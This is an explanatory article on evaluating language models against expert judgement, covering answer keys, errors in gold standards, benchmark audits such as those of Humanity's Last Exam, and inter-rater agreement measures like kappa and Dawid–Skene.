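# Testing language models against expert judgement, and the limits of teachers, professors and credentials as benchmarks

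## What it means to test a model against expert judgement

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. Developers, researchers, regulators and customers want to know how good a given model is at chemistry, medicine or law, and they usually find out by giving it a test. Somebody then has to decide which answers are right. A calculator can check a sum, and a computer can run a piece of software to see whether it works. Most professional questions can't be checked mechanically, so test makers ask experts such as doctors and professors to write down the correct diagnoses or answers. Many studies also give the same test to other experts and report whether the model beat them.

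These two steps are easy to confuse because people with the same job title carry out both. An invented example helps distinguish them.

### One test, two professors and a model

Suppose Professor Marsh, who teaches chemistry, writes a test of 100 questions and, for each, the one answer that will earn the mark. Professor Lowe, from another university, takes the test without having seen those answers. A language model also takes the test. Marsh gives Lowe 88 marks and the model 91.

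Each question or task in a test is an item. Marsh's list of right answers is an answer key. A key is the simplest form of gold standard, the general term for whatever answers or judgements the scorer treats as correct. Accuracy is the share of items on which an answer matches the gold standard, so Lowe's accuracy is 88% and the model's is 91%. Lowe's 88% is also the expert baseline, the score of human experts who take the same test as the model. Accuracy here is narrower than in everyday use, because an answer that matches Marsh's key is correct chemistry only if the key is correct on that item.

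Suppose Marsh also asks everyone to write beside each answer how sure they are. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the answers are right. If Lowe marks 20 answers "90% sure", Lowe is well calibrated on those answers if 18 are right and overconfident if only 12 are. Two test-takers with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in calibration, which matters to anyone deciding which answers to double-check.

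### Author, competitor and judge

Marsh and Lowe are both experts, but Marsh wrote the gold standard, while Lowe takes the test so that the model's score can be compared with an expert's. If the test includes open questions, an expert is also needed to judge the answers. Suppose Marsh replaces ten of the items with tasks like "explain why this reaction gives a poor yield and propose a remedy". No key can list every good answer to that, so an expert has to read what Lowe and the model wrote and decide how good it is.

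Judges usually mark open-ended answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations. Each criterion states one specific expectation and carries points, which are negative if it describes something a good answer avoids. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used physicians' criteria of this kind to score the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. The median summary had 12 criteria, and some had as many as 48. Roughly seven in ten criteria described content the summary should contain, and the rest described content it should leave out. A language model, GPT-4.1, decided whether each summary met each criterion, so the physicians' judgement entered the scores only through the rubric.

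Errors in some of these jobs affect more scores than errors in others. Lowe loses one mark for a wrong answer, but a mistake in Marsh's answer key can change the score of everyone who takes the test, without anyone noticing. A judge who prefers long answers will skew the marks on every open item towards whoever writes at length.

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's large test of paid office work, experts did all three jobs (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished document, spreadsheet or design for each. Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the human's work against the models', without labels, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The judges' preferences decided which work was better, as there was no answer key, and any two judges gave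 the same verdict 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because judges could recognise a model by its style, and one model, Grok, occasionally mentioned its own name.

This kind of result shows how a few professionals judged a model's work against that of another professional, but it does not establish that either piece was good. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the same human work as a meaningful point of reference and acknowledges that it may contain errors.

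### What "as accurate as a professor" leaves open

The chemistry result could fairly be reported as "AI more accurate than chemistry professor", but whether the model beats a professor depends on which one. The model scored 91 and Lowe scored 88. Marsh would score 100, because Marsh's answers are the key, and no chemist could score higher than that, even one who was much better at chemistry. If four of Lowe's colleagues also took the test and the five scores ranged from 71 to 93, the model could beat the average professor but would still score below the best one.

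Researchers choose the human baseline in different ways, and the choice affects the result. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, at least two researchers with directly relevant experience attempted each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. This standard is demanding because, when different people do best on different tasks, no single participant matches the baseline on all of them. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, used a less demanding baseline. They compared an older model with people who had answered case quizzes on the website of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model did significantly better than those readers, which is a weaker finding than doing better than a panel of specialists.

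The result depends on the test items as much as on the expert. If Lowe is an organic chemist and 30 of Marsh's items concern radioactive decay, the model's three-mark lead may come entirely from questions that, at work, Lowe would pass to a colleague.

Results can also depend heavily on the tools and time each side has, as with Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system works through a case step by step, choosing questions and tests, and Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes it as emulating a panel of physicians. In the company's 2025 comparison, it correctly diagnosed 85% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 19.9% for 21 American and British general practitioners and other generalists. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that those doctors had no search engine, textbooks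 or colleagues to consult.

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a newer version of the work. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the general physicians could use textbooks and the internet this time, and that the system was still more than twice as accurate. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, gives the figures as about 83% for the system and about 36% for the physicians, again on 304 cases. The system's score hardly changed between the two reports, while the doctors' score nearly doubled. Access to reference works is the obvious explanation, though the doctors may have differed in other ways as well. "Four times as accurate as doctors" and "twice as accurate as doctors" are both fair summaries of a Microsoft study, but readers can't interpret either without knowing what resources the doctors could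 use. The cases were also highly unusual, and a general physician would probably refer such cases to a specialist.

Finally, it hardly matters who scores Marsh's 90 closed items, but the choice of scorer may decide the result on the ten open ones, particularly if the scorer is Marsh, who has a favourite explanation for poor yields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people stand behind a human baseline, what their qualifications were, how the developers recruited them, how long they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Without those details, readers can't tell what kind of expert the model matched.

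### Repeatable is not the same as right

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. If the model sits Marsh's test five times and scores between 90 and 92 each time, the score is reliable, but it may still not be a valid measure of how good the model is at chemistry.

Litwin and Parente gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same 20 diagnostic puzzles repeatedly. It was right every time on nine puzzles, wrong every time on ten, and right in 90% of attempts on the remaining one. A doctor who repeated a question to check the answer would nearly always have received the same answer, and on half the puzzles that answer was wrong.

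A test can lack validity even when all its answers are correct. Suppose Marsh took half the items from a popular textbook. The textbook may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, and the model may then reproduce the answers without being able to solve a fresh problem of the same kind. Or suppose Marsh says the test measures "the ability to do chemistry", but all 100 items ask for facts and none asks for the design of an experiment. The test then has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can hardly be valid for an ability that its makers have not clearly defined, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles about tests for language models, found that the concepts being measured were often poorly defined.

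*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that repairing individual tests is only part of the work. Wrong answer keys and contamination make a test less dependable, but even a dependable test only estimates an ability, and it takes separate evidence to show that the score reflects that ability. Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, made the same point to Reuters about the multiple-choice medical exams on which models now approach full marks: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team's test is closer to a consultation because the system has to decide what to ask, but it is still a simulation. Fox News included that limit in its headline, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

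### When the expert is wrong

Item 37 on Marsh's test is to find the pH of hydrochloric acid at a concentration of 10⁻⁸ moles per litre. On the pH scale, which measures acidity, pure water at room temperature is 7, acids are lower and alkalis are higher. Students learn to calculate the pH of a strong acid as minus the logarithm of its concentration. That formula gives 8, and Marsh, in a hurry, writes 8 in the answer key. This cannot be right, because adding acid to water does not make it alkaline. At this dilution most of the hydrogen ions come from the water itself, and the full calculation gives 6.98.

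The model answers 6.98 and loses the mark. Lowe makes the same slip as Marsh, answers 8, and gains it.

The central difficulty in testing a model against expert judgement is that the model is marked wrong when it is right and the expert is wrong, if the expert's opinion is the only standard. People who evaluate medical tests know this problem well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that such studies assume a gold standard that is 100% accurate and so count every disagreement as the new test's error, although gold standards that good are rare. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* likewise concludes that a study can count a correct diagnosis as false. The new test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the gold standard's, but it can look better than it is if both tend to go wrong on the same cases, as Lowe and Marsh did. A model that learned its chemistry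 from the textbooks Marsh uses could benefit in this way.

Real answer keys contain slips very like Marsh's. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six physics tests on which leading models seemed to do badly. One item asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are those between stars in the sky. The key's answer was −√2. The model, GPT-5.6-Sol, answered 2 − √2, about 0.59, and got no credit. The reviewer found that the key's worked solution had the right algebra but an arithmetic mistake in the last line. The ratio cannot be negative, because one minus a cosine is never below zero. Of the 308 apparent errors that the physicists traced to a cause, only 19 were the model's own. The others came from faulty questions and keys, or from marking software that did not recognise correct answers in a different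 form.

On four of the six tests, though, the reviewers looked only at answers that the original scoring had marked wrong. They could not have found a case like Lowe's, where a wrong answer is marked right because it matches an error in the answer key, so the audit may overstate the model's accuracy somewhat.

Errors in the answer key mattered less when models were weak. A model that scores 40 on Marsh's test has made dozens of mistakes of its own, so a few bad entries in the key make little difference. A model that scores 91 has lost only nine marks, and three bad entries could account for a third of them. Models now outscore trained professionals on many tests, as the *Science* study found for general physicians. As models improve, people should check a larger share of their apparent errors before accepting them as real.

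Checking also requires experts, and they can disagree. In the physics audit, two reviewers separately examined 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed about 56 of them, so a third review had to decide. Settling a disagreement between experts in this way, or by discussion, is called adjudication. Physicists and chemists can redo the calculation, but where the gold standard is what most experts think, as it often is in medicine, there may be nothing to recalculate. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that on items where the experts behind the gold standard are very divided, an independent expert may score no better than someone answering at random.

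Some questions are too broad for any one specialist to answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking experts to rule out wrong answers to such questions. A cardiologist who cannot name the right diagnosis may still be certain that one of the options is wrong, and enough of these judgements make it possible to estimate a model's accuracy without an answer key.

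## How experts make an answer key, and what errors in the key do to scores

Professor Marsh wrote the chemistry key alone, and nobody checked it before the test. Makers of large tests usually recruit many writers, ask other experts to solve the draft items, settle disagreements and discard any items they can't fix. Mistakes still get in at every stage, and even a modest share of wrong answers in the key changes what a high score means.

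### From recruitment to a finished key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a widely used test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, reports that the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and wanted only questions that leading models failed. A contributor whose answer was wrong could easily meet this requirement, because a model that gave the right answer would be marked as failing.

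Some organisers test experts before admitting them to a panel. Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges of AI answers, gives candidates practice cases. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), it does this to see how thoroughly they reason, whether or not they reach the company's own answers.

Experts next draft the questions, which takes skill beyond knowing the subject. In *Does Educator Training or Experience Affect the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions?*, Webb, Phuong and Naeger (2015) examined 200 unedited radiology questions at the University of California, San Francisco. Four groups had written 50 each: faculty with some training in question writing, faculty without it, residents (doctors in specialist training) and medical students. Two readers who did not know the writers' level checked for 11 common flaws. They found at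 least one in 34% of the trained faculty's questions, compared with 76% for untrained faculty, 74% for residents and 88% for students. The difference between untrained faculty and students was not significant. The trained faculty had received only an hour or two of formal training, but just three people wrote all 50 of their questions, so their better results may partly reflect those individuals rather than the training.

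The most common flaw was an opening that doesn't make the question clear, such as "Nuclear medicine tests are...". Other flaws give the answer away. If a question ends with "is an" and only one option begins with a vowel, a test-taker can choose it by grammar alone. A subtler clue arises when writers create wrong options by varying the right one, because the right answer then has the most in common with the others. Even the trained faculty often made that mistake. These flaws don't make the key wrong, but the clues raise the scores of people who are good at taking tests. An error in the key mostly lowers the scores of people who know the subject.

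Some items have no correct option. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, give an example from MMLU, for years a standard test of models' general knowledge. The item asks how many energy levels a manganese nucleus has and offers 3, 5, 8 and 4. The keyed answer is 3, but the question is unanswerable. They recommend the checklists that educators have long used for writing exams, which require exactly one correct option per question.

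Writing out a full solution catches some mistakes early. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a test that researchers wrote at a workshop, required contributors to do this even though the solutions played no part in scoring the models. In several cases this exposed an error and led to a corrected answer. Marsh might have caught the error in item 37 the same way.

Makers of hard tests often then drop every item that current models answer correctly. HLE's organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Such a filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with what they show. People have relabelled its 50,000 test images twice, so the errors are known. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong,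 compared with 61% for the images that all 66 image-recognition models in the main comparison "failed".

Filtering raises the share of wrong keys when wrongly keyed items survive more often than items in general. The share after filtering equals the share before, multiplied by the survival rate of wrongly keyed items and divided by the survival rate of all items. Suppose that only 3% of HLE's drafts had wrong keys, that nearly all of those survived, and that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate draft. About 16% of the survivors would then have wrong keys. Results from photographs may not carry over to exam questions, and filtering does not always raise the share of errors. Guo found that about 10% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet-A, another filtered collection, which is no worse than ImageNet itself. However, people had picked out clear images by hand after that filter, and the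 filter let models choose among only 200 of the 1,000 possible labels.

The best protection against wrong keys is for other experts to solve the items without seeing the key. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test about what a given character would probably decide, had three experts do this independently for a sample of 176 items. All three chose the keyed option on 157 items, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. HLE's organisers asked reviewers mainly whether a question met the guidelines, and did not expect them to verify every solution in full. Reading somebody else's solution is a weaker check than solving the problem, because a reader can miss a mistake in a plausible derivation. Ansari and colleagues therefore asked reviewers for two of the physics tests in their audit to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

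When experts disagree, an adjudicator or a group decides the answer. In HEART-Bench, a fourth expert ruled on the 19 items on which the others disagreed and upheld the key every time. This expert knew which option was the key, so the rulings are weaker evidence than the blind choices. At Forum AI, a senior expert normally decides. Deeper disagreements go to a larger group and, if that group can't agree, to a majority vote, which always produces a key, even for an item with no single right answer.

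The last step is to remove the items that nobody can repair. Doubtful items cluster in certain fields, so a test that drops them all may no longer cover the same material.

### What a wrong key does to a score

The effect of key errors on a score can be calculated from the model's true accuracy (a), the share of items with a wrong key (e), and the number of options per item (k). The calculation initially assumes that the model's errors are independent of the key's, and that when either is wrong, each wrong option is equally likely.

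The model can earn a mark in two ways. Either the model and the key are both right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of items, or both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. Both are wrong on a share (1 − a)e, and there are k − 1 wrong options, so they coincide on (1 − a)e/(k − 1). Adding the two gives:

observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

With wrong keys on 8% of items and four options per item, the results are:

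| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of lost marks where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 47% | 8% |
| 80% | 74% | 25% |
| 90% | 83% | 43% |
| 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 100% | 92% | 100% |

If 8% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 92%, and one that is right 98% of the time scores about 90%. A model that guesses at random among four options loses nothing, because it matches a wrong answer in the key as often as a right one. As models improve, errors in the key account for more of the marks they lose, from 8% for a model that is right 50% of the time to 80% for one that is right 98% of the time.

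A model that has memorised the key because of contamination scores 100%, although only 92% of its answers are correct. It therefore ranks above the perfect model.

If models' errors are independent of the key's, a more accurate model still scores higher on average, with each extra point of accuracy adding about 0.9 points. Rankings go wrong when models share the key's mistakes. For example, on a 100-item test with eight wrong keys, a model might repeat the key's mistake on four of those eight and correctly answer the other four, along with 90 of the 92 sound items. Its score would match its true accuracy of 94%, because the four marks it gains for wrong answers offset the four it loses for right ones. A model with 98% accuracy and independent mistakes would score only 90%.

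Shared mistakes can raise or lower a score by as much as e, which is eight points here. A shift of that size cannot reverse the order of two models that are 30 points apart. But only a few points separate the leading models near the top of the scale, so agreement with the key's mistakes can determine which ranks first.

There are signs that this happens in practice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined items whose keys appeared to be wrong. One reward model (a model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them) agreed with those keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The first model may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of test.

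### How much a panel helps

Several experts can make a better key than one, provided they make different mistakes. If three experts each answer a two-option question correctly 83% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 57% of the time (0.83³) and exactly two are right 35% of the time (3 × 0.83² × 0.17). The majority is therefore right 92% of the time. The panel's key would have 8% errors, the rate used in the table above, compared with 17% for a key written by one of these experts.

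The three experts agree on about 58% of questions, and they are right on 99% of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 83% of the time, no better than a single expert. An organiser with little money for adjudication should therefore spend it on the split questions.

All this assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If the three share the same misconceptions, as teachers of the same subject sometimes do, they make the same errors and the majority is right only 83% of the time. In a more realistic case, one question in ten touches on a misconception that all three share, and their other errors are independent. The majority is then right 88% of the time, and adding experts with the same misconception could not raise that above 90%. An answer key may therefore be more accurate if it comes from three chemists who learned from different textbooks than from ten who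 learned from the same one.

### What audits have found

Researchers found wrong answers in MMLU's key years ago, and Land and Bikel cite an earlier audit that found enough of them to change the ranking of models. Since leading models now score over 90% on MMLU, researchers have turned to harder tests, above all HLE.

HLE's organisers audited the test before release. They recruited students from top American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full, and revised the test after the first round. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the key. If the key were wrong in every such case, a perfect model would score about 85%.

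In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, said that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. HLE's makers report about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Their figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an item as disputed, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's. They defend their own stricter rule because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter, which the others had missed. They also say that some answers rest on contributors' own laboratory experience. That may be true, but an answer that outsiders can't check is a weak basis for marking anyone wrong.

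The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 items. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution. Models then attempted each question eight times, and a further group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty items, which fixed 1,143 of them, and the remaining 689 stayed uncertain. In one medical item, the key named the wrong part of the brainstem as the source of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye.

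The three-quarters of HLE items that did not pass the audit include some with correct answers, because the auditors passed an item only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The change in model scores gives a better idea of the damage. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43% on the whole test, and from 14% to 52% on items whose question or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those items, they make up about a quarter of the text-only questions. Among items that failed the first check, more than a third of the mathematics answers were definitely wrong, while most engineering and humanities answers were uncertain.

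Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions, or 43%. The true number could be higher, because they examined only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. Dropping the faulty questions left 116 and raised the model's score from 47% to 79%.

Correcting a key sometimes changes how models rank. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a test in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. The corrections changed the ranking of methods. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that public rankings shifted after faulty tasks were removed. The shift can also be small. In ImageNet-Hard, another filtered image collection, Guo estimates that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Rescoring with corrected labels changed the best model's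 accuracy by about one point and moved the top ten models by two places at most.

### Using models to find wrong keys

Experts can't re-solve every item in every test, so auditors increasingly use models to choose which items to check. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven tests. Stronger models agree with the key more often than weaker ones on sound items, but the pattern often reverses when the key is wrong, because stronger models find the true answer and are marked wrong. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted two curves, one assuming that a very strong model would always match the key and the other assuming that it never would. They flagged an item as suspect if the second curve fitted better.

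Of the 200 strongest suspects, 95% had wrong keys. A much simpler signal, how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, did nearly as well at 91.5%. However, a language model decided which keys were wrong, after weighing the opinions of several other models. On a graduate-level science test, where judging the keys takes expertise, Land and Bikel assumed that every key was right. We therefore learn little from their figures about the expert-level items for which test makers most need help.

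Errors also spread from one test to another, because test makers often build new tests out of old ones. Using this method, Land and Bikel found mistakes from a well-known set of school mathematics problems and from a successor to MMLU repeated unchanged in later tests.

Models can also all reject a correct key. In four attempts at an HLE problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6-Sol always applied a centre-of-mass rule that does not hold when the fragments land at different times. An auditor who took the model's consistency as proof would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For this reason, Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers only to prompt expert review. But their models also proposed repairs, and the physics reviewers saw an AI-written assessment of each disputed HLE question. In both cases, an expert short of time might lean towards the model's view.

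The greater danger is correcting only the items where a model's answer differs from the key. The earlier model, which answers 94 of 100 items correctly and repeats four of the key's eight mistakes, loses six marks. If auditors check those six items and correct the four wrong keys among them, its score rises from 94% to 98%. Its four false answers that matched the key still earn marks, because nobody checked them. A perfect model scores 96% on the partly corrected test and still ranks below it. A model that had memorised the whole key would keep its score of 100%, because none of its answers would differ from the key.

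Auditors can also favour a model by using its failures to choose which questions to check, because dropping faulty questions that one model failed tends to help that model most. Ansari and colleagues audited several tests this way, including PHYBench, where GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first, though they also replaced marking software that had rejected many correct answers. For two other tests, they reviewed questions regardless of what the model had answered. On the one about condensed matter, they found faults in 30 of 50 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% after repairs. It came first on both tests, so selective checking probably does not explain its lead or most of the rise in its scores.

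Checking every item is the surest remedy but often costs too much. All contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* could see every question with its solution and the models' answers, and a language model then reviewed each question. After that, the authors rechecked the items no model had solved. For a larger test, auditors can check the disputed items and a random sample of the answers that earned full marks. If a longer test had the same proportions as the 100-item example, a random sample of 100 full-mark answers would reveal about four wrong keys that an audit of disputed items would miss.

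## Scoring models when experts disagree

The pH value in Marsh's key is easy to correct because the calculation has one right result, but the ten open items are harder to score. Suppose Marsh gives the model's proposal for improving a poor yield 4 out of 10 and Lowe gives it 8. How well the model did depends on why their marks differ.

### Why experts give different answers

Lowe and Marsh may disagree because Lowe misread a temperature and approved a step that would destroy the product. Lowe will change the mark once Marsh points this out. Or the question may be vague. It asks for "a remedy" without mentioning cost, so Marsh marks down an expensive catalyst that Lowe accepts. A clearer question would bring their marks together. They may also differ in judgement, because Marsh cares more about a safe procedure and Lowe about a high yield. In that case, they might understand why they disagree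 after discussing it, but still give different marks.

Asking the same experts again can help show why they disagree. If Marsh marks the answer afresh a month later and gives it 7, much of the gap between the professors may be inconsistency. If Marsh gives it 4 again and Lowe gives it 8 again, they probably have different standards or read the question differently.

Vague questions tend to confuse both experts and models. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), South African researchers had panels of three specialists assess 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Some questions let the specialists tick several reasons for a verdict, and they often ticked opposite ones, such as "appropriate methodology" and "inappropriate methodology". Two of the four models returned the whole list of options without choosing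 any. The researchers sensibly left these questions out of the comparison.

Differences of judgement are harder to specify, partly because experts can't always say what criteria they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small, older model reproduce the scores that nine specialists gave business ideas. Adding a specialist's own written criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The specialists wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and a stronger model might have used the criteria better. Still, an expert's rubric may leave out part of what that expert bases judgements on.

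### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two examiners mark 100 scripts as pass or fail. They agree on 90 of them, and each examiner passes 80. Ninety per cent sounds impressive, but two people who pass most scripts will often agree by luck. If they handed out their passes at random, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the scripts and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is inter-rater agreement corrected for this:

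kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The examiners agreed 90% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the 68% expected by chance. The largest possible improvement over chance was 32 points, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

The same 90% agreement can produce a very different kappa. If each examiner passes 95 of 100 scripts, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa falls slightly below zero. Kappa is this low because each examiner fails five scripts, but they never fail the same one.

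Kappa also identifies a model that gives every script the same verdict. If an examiner passes 80% of scripts, a model that passes every script agrees with the examiner on 80% of them, but its kappa is 0. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 models score replies that challenge hateful posts. Four of the models gave every reply the same score in 47 of their 48 trials.

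When examiners award marks instead of a pass or fail, researchers usually use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of four marks counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

Reporting only the percentage of "consensus" can mislead. In the breast cancer study, at least two of the three experts chose the same option on 92% of multiple-choice answers, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle larger panels, was only 0.34. Two out of three is an easy standard to meet, because on a yes-or-no question at least two of any three experts must agree.

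### Comparing the model with a second expert

Researchers often ask whether a model agrees with experts as well as experts agree among themselves. If examiners reach a kappa of only 0.69 with each other, it would be odd to reject a model because it reaches only 0.69 with them.

A model can agree with examiners more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two examiners each give the right verdict on 90% of scripts, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 90%.

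The comparison fails when the examiners share a mistake. Suppose neat handwriting leads both of them to pass ten bad scripts out of 100, and they make independent slips on the other 90 as before. They now agree on about 84 scripts. A model that passes the same ten bad scripts but marks the other 90 correctly agrees with each examiner on 91. A model that marks all 100 correctly agrees with each examiner on only 81, so it looks worse than a second examiner.

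Scoring by agreement also penalizes an unusually good judge. If four examiners out of five fail to see that an unorthodox proof works, the fifth agrees with nobody, while a model that copies the majority scores very well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove that under their measure the "optimal" judge of items with fixed categories always predicts the panel's majority vote. Agreement with a panel therefore can't show that a model is better than the panel's best member. Showing this takes other evidence, such as a checked proof or a patient's later outcome.

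### Combining several experts' answers

The simplest way to handle disagreement is a majority vote. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) used the majority mark from three people as the reference for 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. Voting is good at filtering out independent slips, but it can't fix a vague question, and when experts differ in judgement, the minority view is counted as an error.

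Adjudication costs more, but it can correct the majority. English exam boards use a form of it to check their examiners. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, official guidance from June 2026, most boards that mark on screen have senior examiners agree the right marks for a selection of students' answers before marking starts. The boards then mix these answers, called "seeds", at random with the others that examiners mark. An examiner whose marks differ from the agreed ones is departing from the board's standard, though the senior examiners could in principle all be wrong.

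If the disagreement is a matter of judgement, it may be better to keep the full spread of answers. Suppose six out of ten doctors would operate on a patient and four would wait. A majority vote would mark "wait" as wrong. A scorer could instead give 0.6 of a mark for "operate" and 0.4 for "wait", but a model would still score highest by always choosing the more popular option. To reward a model for recognising that doctors disagree, the scorer could ask it how likely a doctor is to choose each option and compare its answer with the 60–40 split. This requires more experts per item, since three opinions are too few to reliably tell a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one.

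The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates each judge's reliability without an answer key. It starts with a provisional verdict on every script, such as the majority's. From these verdicts it estimates how often each judge passes good scripts and how often they pass bad ones. It then uses these rates to recalculate how likely each script is to be good, updates the rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

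Suppose the tables show that Adams passes 95% of good scripts and 5% of bad ones, while Brown and Clark each pass 70% of good scripts and 40% of bad ones. Adams fails a script that the other two pass. The probability of those three verdicts is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if the script is good and 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if it is bad. If good and bad scripts are equally common, this script is about 86% likely to be bad, although the majority passed it.

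The calculation assumes that the judges err independently. If Brown and Clark trained together and share a misconception, their agreement can make them look reliable and Adams look like the poor judge. The method also works poorly with only two judges, because a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to only two models, which were classifying comments in computer code, and used 400 human labels as a starting point.

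Later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene with GLAD, which allows some items to be harder than others but gives each judge a single ability score instead of a full error table. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites CARE, which tries to model the biases judges share. The best protection is still to include some items whose answers are known independently, because the judges' answers alone can't distinguish a bias they all share from the truth.

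### Testing whether a model could replace a panel member

Calderon and colleagues' test assesses whether a model would be an acceptable substitute for one more human judge. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The tester sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the rest of the panel, then repeats this for each person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them by a statistically reliable margin.

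A model can "beat" a person in this test without doing better, because the scoring includes an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 10 percentage points against crowdworkers (people recruited online for small tasks) and 20 against experts, so it is largest where human judgement is most expensive. Mistakes often matter most there too, so a hospital should probably choose a smaller allowance.

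The results depend heavily on the question. Calderon and colleagues tested versions of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o on images of skin lesions. The models passed on colour, for example, but struggled to judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border.

This test requires the same people to judge all or most of the items, which is rare in large projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws three human answers for each item, swaps one for the model's, and measures whether the panel's agreement falls. By default, the model passes only if the data show that the swap raises disagreement by less than a tenth. They tried 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Every model passed on restaurant reviews,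 but none passed on a collection about loneliness. People agreed very closely on that collection (0.90 on a kappa-like scale), and even the most successful substitution cut agreement to 0.61.

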